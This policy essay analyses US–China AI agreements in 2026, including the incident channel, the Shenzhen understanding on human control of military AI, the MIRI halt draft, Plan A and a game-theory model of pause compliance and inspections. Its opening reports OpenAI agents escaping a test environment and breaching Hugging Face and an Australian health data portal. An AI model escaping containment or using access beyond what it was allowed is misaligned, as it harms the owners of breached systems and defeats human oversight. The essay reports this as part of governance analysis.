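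Experts who spoke to the US international broadcaster VOA suggested different thresholds for when the United States and China would have to tell each other about an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The United States would have had to tell China about this under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's. An OpenAI agent also breached a government health data portal in Australia, which Triolo's threshold would not cover because it only includes access to resources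 in the United States or China.

Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them, since a government can't share information it doesn't have. So even the least demanding kind of agreement involves some domestic regulation. Each government also has to answer when the other calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

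### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This comes close to the second rung of the ladder, shared testing practice, but doesn't reach it, because each government could still test models as it likes, or not at all.

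Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. The next day Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

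Bessent gave two versions of the understanding in the same sentence. The first covered "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing a target, and the second covered only major actions, which might not. The word "involved" is also vague, since it arguably describes an officer who approves every machine recommendation within a second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither version appeared in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

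The Chinese account differs. Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, cites Xinhua for Xi's remark that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This remark covers more than military decisions, but it is a call by Xi rather than an agreement. Global Times doesn't mention a military agreement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout did record a joint pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own account.

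| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September dialogue | Agreed, on "super intelligence", next exchange by November | Agreed, on AI, next exchange in November |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military decisions | Bessent: both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in major ones | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |
| Safeguards | Trump: the two countries will set up joint guardrails | The two sides will cooperate more on AI |

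The first two rows list agreements that both governments have put in writing. The third is an American official's report of a conversation. It may well be accurate, as nothing in the Chinese account contradicts it and Xi had affirmed something similar about nuclear weapons two years earlier. But a Chinese official could deny it without contradicting a written text.

Some reports went further and said the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase is based on an interview Trump gave to NBC on the day of the meeting. He said they had agreed that guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis, but when asked what that meant, he replied that they hadn't gone into definitions (Reuters, via HuffPost Greece). "Minimum guardrails" is therefore Trump's loose description of a conversation, and it would be a mistake to cite it as the name of an agreement.

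Trump told reporters on 20 November that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The statement still marks a shift from September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails at all. Shortly before the trip, he told CBS that he didn't mind them, as long as they didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). By then he was under pressure over a growing number of technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

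Trump still opposed global rules on AI when he met Xi, telling the APEC summit in Shenzhen that day that the United States rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for countries to cooperate on AI safety. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

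### Does the size of the demand explain who joined?

The table lists the main texts in rough order of how much they asked. The order is debatable, especially in the middle.

| Text | What it asked of governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 Carolina Principles, 2026 | To rely on existing rules where possible | Joined | Joined |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | To support voluntary initiatives | Joined | Joined |
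| UN scientific panel, 2026 | To approve 40 experts | Voted against | Voted for |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | To acknowledge the risks and study them together | Joined | Joined |
| Paris statement, 2025 | To share a list of priorities | Refused | Joined |
| US–China dialogue and channel, 2026 | To talk, and to set up a contact for incidents | Joined | Joined |
| A Coruña principles, 2026 | To keep humans responsible for AI weapons | Did not sign | Did not sign |
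| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | To work out thresholds for severe risk | Joined | Did not sign |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | To protect rights by law, with exemptions | Signed, not ratified | Not in the talks |

The United States and China both joined the two mildest texts, and neither joined all of the last three, so the size of the demand seems to matter somewhat. But the evidence is weak, because the Seoul statement is the only case in the table where China was present and declined a more specific request that the United States accepted. Even there, China may have objected to a Western-led process as much as to the thresholds.

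The American refusals match the change of government much more closely than the size of the demands. Under Biden, the United States joined the Bletchley, Seoul and Council of Europe texts. Under Trump, it turned down the Paris statement and the UN panel, though both asked for less than the Council of Europe convention. The new administration disliked international bodies and regulation, and both texts involved some of each.

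In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to join 35 other countries in signing principles on human responsibility for AI weapons. Nine months later, if Bessent is right, their leaders agreed on something similar in a private meeting in Shenzhen. That understanding may have been easier to reach because it bound only the two countries, or because it was unwritten and covered only major operations. The second explanation is less encouraging, since it would mean they accepted the idea once it was vague enough.

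Downs and colleagues' point about easy treaties applies to most of these agreements. Neither government has said it wants machines to launch major military operations, so both can probably comply with the Shenzhen understanding without changing any plans. The G20 ministers endorsed a light-touch approach that several of them already preferred. The incident channel is the most likely exception, because a government that used it would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival. But it would be an exception only if the two sides agree on when they must use it.

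Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be near the most the relationship can accommodate, according to VOA. He argues that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Others see small agreements as a foundation for larger ones. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that red lines and limits on releasing models might come eventually, but only after gradual confidence-building has restored some trust. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something of value. One dialogue they use as a model is the two militaries' talks on safety at sea. China cancelled a round in 2022, after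 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed the talks in 2024. This suggests that a narrow dialogue can survive a quarrel but may be suspended when it would be most useful.

Events so far in 2026 fit the optimists' view slightly better. In six months the two governments went from agreeing to talk, to a channel, to an expected exchange on testing, which is further than the 2024 talks got. But there is no public sign that either has asked the other for a compute cap, a halt, or inspections of its laboratories. McGuire could be right that they would refuse such demands, but the record of what they have signed can't confirm it because it contains no large demands.

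## Would the United States and China join a total halt?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly asked the other for a halt, so neither has publicly refused such a request. But researchers have drafted an agreement the two could sign, and an economist has modelled whether they would keep to it.

### The MIRI draft

The most complete proposal is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. Member countries would promise not to develop superintelligence by any means, and to stop anyone on their territory from developing it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI could do this, so the detailed rules limit training runs, chips and research instead.

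| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No restriction | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars | More than two years |

Developers could give models that already exist up to 10²³ operations of further training.

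No one could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100s without supervision. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Anyone with a larger cluster would have 120 days to move it to a declared data centre. They would still own the chips and could run existing models on them, but would have to switch them off if inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing. Members would also track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and the governing council could limit how many chips members make each year.

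The research rules would ban research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and improvements to AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but a cap alone would soon stop working. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The study behind that estimate attributes about two years of that progress to the transformer, the design used in today's language models. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. That may be feasible, because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total.

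Countries outside the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression.

The same article applies to members suspected of cheating, which is a very large demand in itself. The United States and China would each be accepting that the other might lawfully strike its data centres. The council would review each strike afterwards, but it acts by unanimity, so the country that carried out the strike could apparently block a ruling against itself. A country would have to give up its large chip clusters before leaving the agreement, and other members could still attack it later.

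### Why stop everything dangerous?

Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe and that one built anywhere would threaten everyone. They want to stop well short of any level that might be dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Stopping early would also be much less intrusive, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones.

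They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify all of this. If a halt removed the whole risk, a government that believed the 10% figure should accept one as long as it valued avoiding extinction more than ten times as much as what it would give up by halting. Most governments presumably would, but persuading them to believe the figure is harder.

The longer governments wait, the more a halt has to cover. Scher and colleagues thought the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence just by being run. Models have improved a lot since then. If current ones can do a large share of AI research, the draft's own reasoning implies that letting companies keep running them is no longer safe, and a halt would have to cover their use too.

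Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. When they published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they repeated that the political will did not exist. They present the full text as something to have ready in case that changes, and they describe a staged route towards it.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an unchecked AI race ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, which presents a plan for avoiding both, called Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, but does think they can slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

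Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the plan, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms control deal that would let the United States and China take their time over safety without worrying that the other is cutting corners. The timetable comes from Gan's summary and a Japanese trade report, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

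| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China reach a deal and temporarily stop developing new models. Existing ones stay in use |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–35 | The use of AI spreads in stages, with no system allowed beyond the level of top human experts |
| 2035–40 | Frontier development pauses at that level while researchers work out how to make AI reliably safe |
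| 2040 | Development restarts, towards superintelligence |

Plan A would require much less economic sacrifice than the MIRI draft. In its scenario, AI does about 85% of all work by 2035, the economy roughly doubles every year, and each American receives a dividend of around $1 million a year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor. A finance ministry would want to know how those figures were calculated, but a government that expected even a fraction of the gains would have much less reason to refuse.

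The two plans differ on how capable AI can safely become before a long pause. Scher and colleagues would stop before AI can automate AI research. Plan A would allow systems as good as the best human experts, which could presumably do such research very well, and would rely on joint controls to keep that research in check. Scher and colleagues consider it an irresponsible gamble to count on early human-level AI to solve the safety problem, because that AI might itself be unsafe. If they are right, Plan A makes its demand more acceptable by leaving much of the danger in place.

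Plan A also has an end date, whereas the MIRI halt would last until conditions are met, possibly for decades. The end date should make Plan A easier to negotiate, because bad terms matter less when they expire.

But the timetable leaves very little room for delay. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) put superintelligence in 2030 if the two governments don't act, a year after the proposed deal. They describe the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In *Plan A*, a post published the day after *AI 2040*, Larsen (2026) wrote that the group was still very uncertain about the best strategy and listed the plan's feasibility as a subject for further research.

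### Would either side keep a pause?

Even if both governments signed, each would have to worry that the other was carrying on in secret. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this problem in a November 2026 preprint. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind.

If the leader stops alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six. Much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as it gets closer. In the simplest version of the model, u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops:

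catch-up time / original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If the follower gets about four-fifths of its progress from copying, a six-month lead would last a year during a pause. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much copying would produce it. Scher and colleagues, who assume that a pause would not slow the follower, estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months.

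An agreement allows a longer pause than the leading country could take alone. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. The follower's cooperation therefore makes little difference in the first year, but a joint pause can continue, and after 24 months the risk falls to 7%. That figure assumes that whichever country finishes first can also remove the danger from the other's AI; without that assumption, the risk after 24 months is 79%.

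Gan then uses assumed numbers to ask whether each country would rather pause or advance. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one gets ahead by cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 90% of 3 (1 for survival and 2 for its half of control), minus 0.2, which is 2.5. The table gives one country's payoff in each case.

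| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Both countries do better by pausing together than by racing, with payoffs of 2.5 and 1.0 respectively. But whatever one country does, the other does better by advancing, so without monitoring they race.

Monitoring can change this. If one country catches the other cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of being caught in time is p, the expected payoff from cheating is 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p), compared with 2.5 for complying. The two are equal when p is about 32%, so a one-in-three chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating.

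However, inspectors have to detect the violation within the response window. At the start of the pause, this window is 12 months, the time the follower needs to catch up. If it shrinks to six months, inspectors need to be twice as good at finding violations to keep the same 32% chance. Better monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing together. At the cost Gan assumes, they can afford enough monitoring only while the window is at least 6.89 months long.

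The window shrinks because companies keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating after 24 months still has to match the same frozen model, but its own research is four times as fast as it would have been at the start. More chips don't speed up copying, so the window shrinks by about half, from 12 months to 5.74, rather than by three-quarters.

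| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation lasts through month 18.9 of the planned 36-month pause. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts through month 31.8, when too little time remains for a country that cheats to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries never agree to pause.

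Faster chip growth also makes cooperation end sooner. If computing power doubles every three months, cooperation ends after month 10.9. Slower chip growth lets cooperation last longer, so the MIRI draft's optional limit on chip production seems more important than its place near the end of an article suggests.

Gan also considers a term requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, verified by inspectors. This makes the pause safer, so both sides value it more and have less reason to cheat. Cooperation then holds through month 25.5.

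More equal rivals have a harder time reaching an agreement. If the follower were six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at Gan's standard monitoring cost. This is a reason to negotiate before China closes the gap in chips, though the United States may be least willing to negotiate while it is well ahead.

### How far to trust the model

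This is a single preprint, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. The results are sensitive to them. When he replaces the assumed risks with those from his own simulation, racing is so dangerous that a leader who catches the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating until month 6.1, by which time safety research has made a race less deadly. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. A government that wants a halt because it fears a race may therefore have trouble convincing its rival that it would end the halt if the rival cheated.

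Gan's model also leaves out the risk that monitoring reveals something a rival could use in a war, and counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In the test-ban talks, Khrushchev objected that inspections would be spying. If Beijing or Washington feels the same way about inspectors in its data centres, monitoring is more burdensome than Gan assumes, and cooperation ends sooner or never begins.

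A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worthwhile on average, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, a secret advance at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. Few defence ministries would accept that risk if they thought losing the race meant losing everything.

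Gan's dates are not a forecast for Plan A either, because his example begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and lasts three years, while Plan A's long pause begins at a higher level of AI capability and lasts five. The more useful point is that an agreement that is safe when the parties sign it can become unsafe even if nobody cheats. Negotiators would therefore need to limit chip growth or keep improving the inspections.

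### What Washington and Beijing have said about slowing down

Trump became more open to guardrails between September and November 2026, as long as they didn't leave the United States well behind China, but none of his remarks was an offer to slow down. In Shenzhen he rejected global regulation, which also seems to rule out anything like the technical body in the MIRI draft.

Trump's condition concerns which country is ahead. A verified halt by both countries could meet it more easily than a slowdown by the United States alone, because American models would keep their lead of seven or eight months if both stopped at today's level.

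Beijing has a reason to refuse a total halt, because stopping now would fix China in second place. Xi's call to keep AI under human control goes further in principle than anything Trump has said, but Xi hasn't publicly proposed that anyone stop or slow development. The Chinese side's reported worry about loose American regulation suggests that Beijing might well welcome American restraint, but it doesn't show how much restraint Beijing would accept for itself.

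On this evidence, neither government would sign the MIRI draft today. Plan A doesn't require them to sign anything until 2029. Trump's term ends that January, so the decision would almost certainly fall to his successor.

### The lost lead

The most common American objection to a halt is that it would give up the US lead in AI, and Scher and colleagues concede this. Existing models would stay in use, but American companies could no longer develop better ones with their much larger supply of chips.

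They reply that the lead is worth little if it leads to a superintelligence nobody can control. Even if a company managed to control one, they expect perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power, which would hardly be a victory for the United States as a whole. Plan A adds, according to ITmedia, that the race itself could cause a war, because countries that fear domination would be tempted to attack the leader's data centres before it finished.

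These are good replies to a government that already takes the danger seriously. One that doesn't will see only the loss.

In Gan's model, cooperation also ends sooner when the leader is more confident. If the leader expects to win 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, cooperation ends after month 10.8 instead of 18.9. The leader is more willing to cooperate, but the follower gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to cheat.

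### Secret projects

A halt also creates an incentive to cheat, because the more completely one side stops, the more the other gains by continuing. Scher and colleagues reply that large projects are hard to hide. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is visible from its size and electricity use, and they think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

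By their own figures, 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days, so a government could break the rule with a cluster that might go undetected. But that run would be smaller than the one behind DeepSeek's R1. The same 1,000 chips would need about eight months to repeat the training of GPT-4, which is several years old. A secret project that aimed to overtake the frontier by computing power alone would need far more chips and run a much higher risk of detection.

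Scher and colleagues worry more about secret research. They acknowledge that a few people with ordinary hardware might look for an entirely different way to build AI, and that a ban on this would be difficult to verify. They rely partly on whistleblowers, who would be entitled to asylum abroad. Whistleblowing might work in a company with hundreds of staff who fear superintelligence themselves, but it is much less likely to work in a small military laboratory that picks its people for loyalty.

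### Unequal belief in the danger

A government that thinks the risk is small will think it would give up a lot for little benefit by halting, however good the inspections are. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would find the political will if they understood the danger. They also say a halt would help with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the misuse of AI for biological weapons, so a government could support it without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

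The appeal to other problems is the more promising of the two, although a government worried mainly about biological weapons could reasonably prefer a narrower agreement on those. The claim about understanding is hard to test, and informed people disagree. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than humans at everything would turn out extremely badly. That is a large share, but many of their colleagues also understood the technology and gave a lower chance.

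Visible accidents may change minds faster than arguments do. Trump became more open to guardrails while he was under pressure over technology outages at home. But outages are far less severe than extinction, and they may build support for better security rather than for a halt.

### China's economy

China wants AI for economic growth as well as for security, and a halt would stop Chinese companies just as they are trying to catch up. Scher and colleagues reply that the most useful applications would still be available, since companies could run existing models and develop specialised systems for industry and medicine. Plan A offers more, because computing power and robot production would spread to many countries during years of extremely fast growth.

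The MIRI draft also offers an economic benefit that its critics tend to overlook. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, subject to tracking. This would reverse years of American export controls on China. Access to the best American chips might be quite valuable to Chinese companies, even if they could use them only to run models, not to train larger ones.

But the ban on chip research would hurt China more than the United States. China's emerging chip industry is still behind, and it would have to stop improving its AI chips. China could buy better ones only as long as the agreement lasted, and it would need American consent to buy the machines for making them. Beijing would be accepting long-term dependence on its main rival for the technology that both consider most important. The research ban may be the hardest term in the draft for a Chinese leader to accept.

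## How much disclosure and inspection can rivals accept?

The MIRI draft would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's data centres. Whether either government could accept that depends partly on what else the inspectors would learn.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals don't agree to the balance of power that an arms race would produce, since this would save them the expense of racing. The usual explanation, that each fears the other would cheat in secret, can't fully account for this, because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting its rival inspect it.

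"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. A team that checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting side would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned (the security requirement). Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

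### When a deal exists

Suppose B promises not to build a weapon and A inspects. This example simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model and uses invented numbers. The deal is worth 25 to B. Cheating lowers B's payoff by 1 and has a 20% chance of producing the weapon, which would be worth 70 to B. If the attempt fails, B still gets 25 unless the inspectors notice, in which case it gets nothing.

If the inspectors have a 40% chance of noticing, cheating is worth 14 from the chance of success, plus 12 from the chance of failing unnoticed, minus the cost of 1. That comes to 25, the same as complying, so A needs at least a 40% chance of detection.

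The deal is worth 12 to A. Inspections also give A information it could use in a war or an arms race, worth 2 for every ten percentage points of detection. Above 60% detection, this information is worth more than the deal, so A would do better to break the deal and exploit the information. Any detection level between 40% and 60% therefore supports an agreement.

Now suppose B makes its other secret weapons in the same factories, so the same inspections reveal twice as much. A is tempted to break the deal at anything above 30%, so B can't safely accept more. But A can't rely on less than 40%, so there is no deal, even though both would be better off with one.

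If inspections revealed nothing except whether B was complying, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting the weapon was, because they could add inspections until cheating stopped being worthwhile.

How much inspections reveal depends on the weapon and the country. Warships are large, slow to build and easy to tell from merchant ships, so rivals hardly need inspectors. Cyber weapons have none of these properties. Inspections are also more dangerous for a country where the army runs everything than for one where private companies own the relevant sites and the press already reports most of what inspectors might find.

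The size of the demand also affects how much inspection an agreement needs. A state could gain far more from hiding one nuclear weapon if it is allowed none than if it is allowed a hundred. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a total ban needs closer monitoring than a limit. This is a problem for a halt to AI development, which would need more intrusive inspections than a generous compute cap, even if inspectors checked the same chips.

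But a wider scope can make monitoring easier. Between the world wars, governments couldn't verify limits on military vehicles because civilian factories could switch to making them. Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check, though everyone would have lost their cars and lorries. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. States don't want to give up the civilian ones. In AI, inspectors could check a ban on all large training runs more easily than a ban on military ones, but the broader ban would stop more useful work.

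### Secrets worth protecting

Some of Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched the country for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams.

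Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at these sites. American officials took this as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

A state may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspections that would have made limits on armies and air forces possible. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only because other countries didn't know. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

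During the Cold War, better spying sometimes removed the need for inspectors. A 1964 American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed, but the SALT I agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. The agreement limited launchers rather than missiles because satellites couldn't see inside the silos.

These cases make it hard to dismiss the risk that inspections expose too much, but they don't show how often that risk prevents an agreement. The arms races Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but other causes contributed to all of them, so the figure doesn't measure how much spending resulted from this risk. It is also hard to tell whether officials refused inspections because of the security risk or cited the risk because they didn't want an agreement.

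### The INF inspections

According to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), the American draft of February 1982 in the talks on intermediate-range missiles called for strict verification but did not specify how it would work. Satellites were not enough for verification this time, because the Soviet SS-20 had a mobile launcher that could move at night.

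Washington's solution was to let inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman date this proposal to the first round of talks, which ended in 1983. The National Security Archive (2019), which published declassified records of the negotiations, dates it to March 1987. Both could be right if American officials used the phrase for years before making a detailed proposal.

The Soviet Union then surprised the Americans by accepting intrusive inspections. In April 1987 Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more verification than the United States was prepared for. The chief Soviet negotiator pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the factory gates, while his side would let inspectors inside.

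American officials now had to consider that Soviet inspectors in American factories might learn about stealth technology and radar. They nicknamed the broadest inspection proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let the Soviets inspect a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA recommended no inspections at all. General William Burns, who ran the US arms control agency and later wrote the history with Bohlen, told Congress in 1988 that inspection anywhere at any time unnecessarily put American security at risk.

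The final treaty was narrower, but still more intrusive than any before it. Each side declared its missiles and bases. Inspectors checked the declarations, watched the other side destroy its missiles, and kept a constant watch outside one factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

The Votkinsk plant nearly wrecked the agreement because it had made the banned SS-20 and also made the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed, and the two had almost identical first stages. The American side learned this only in the last weeks of the talks. Inspectors might miss an SS-20 if they opened none of the canisters leaving the plant, but opening every one would reveal the SS-25's secrets. American engineers had developed an X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage, where the missiles differed, through the closed canister. The Soviets later complained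 that its images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

Soviet leaders had also decided that some of their secrets weren't worth protecting. In a 1986 Politburo debate about inspecting conventional forces, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him because inspections would embarrass the army more than they would endanger the country.

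Coe and Vaynman think the treaty became possible because both sides came to see the inspections as fairly safe. But the Soviet reassessment came under Gorbachev, who wanted a deal much more than his predecessors had, so the two explanations are hard to separate. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty from domestic political changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

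### Managed access for chemical weapons

In April 1984 the United States presented a draft ban on chemical weapons that would have opened any military or government-owned site to inspection at short notice. A CIA memorandum from that March records that the Defense Department wanted unimpeded access. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department opposed this, and thought the United States shouldn't propose terms it couldn't accept itself.

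In the chemical weapons talks, the Soviet Union accepted the principle of mandatory inspections in 1987. American officials then grew more worried about their own secret sites, and by 1991 the United States was proposing weaker terms. Britain, which had held practice inspections at its own military bases, helped work out a compromise called managed access, which lets inspected countries protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

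The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The host can't refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council votes within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. The host does get some time to prepare.

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
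| At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | The host receives notice |
| 12 hours after they arrive | The host starts recording all vehicles leaving the site |
| 24 hours | If the host objects to the boundary the inspectors requested, it proposes another |
| 36 hours | Inspectors reach the edge of the site |
| 108 hours | Inspectors get access inside the boundary they requested |
| Up to 84 hours of inspection | Inspectors leave, unless both sides agree to extend |

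A host that uses all the time allowed can keep inspectors out for five days after the minimum notice. During that time it can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of seeing them all, and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. If it doesn't give full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

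In five days a host could easily hide a document, but it probably couldn't clean every trace of nerve agent out of a factory, and it would struggle to drive the stocks away while someone was recording the vehicles. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work. The Chemical Weapons Convention does show that most of the world's governments, including the American, Russian and Chinese ones, can accept inspections of undeclared sites if the host keeps some control over what inspectors see.

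In both sets of talks, Washington asked for access that it didn't want to give in return. This was safe as long as Moscow refused, and American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections partly to look better than the Soviets when the Soviets rejected them. Neither treaty collapsed when Moscow changed its mind, so the excessive demands did no lasting harm and may even have helped make intrusive inspection normal. Still, a government that proposes unlimited inspection of AI projects should first ask its own intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories whether they could accept it.

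### What would full disclosure reveal about AI?

Full disclosure of AI projects would cover very different kinds of information. A compute cap needs only some of it.

| Item | What a rival could do with it | Does a compute cap need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Estimate total capacity | Yes |
| Location of data centres | Plan sabotage or an attack | Yes, at least while inspectors count chips in person |
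| Size of each training run | Guess which models are coming | Yes |
| Training methods and data | Copy them | No, though some checks use them |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a model) | Run the model, or search it for weaknesses | No |
| Military uses | Prepare countermeasures | No |

Even the items in the first three rows are sensitive. A rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets, and the MIRI draft would allow members to attack the data centres of a suspected cheat. But the weights are probably the most damaging item to lose, because a rival could copy in an afternoon a model that had taken months and a great deal of money to train.

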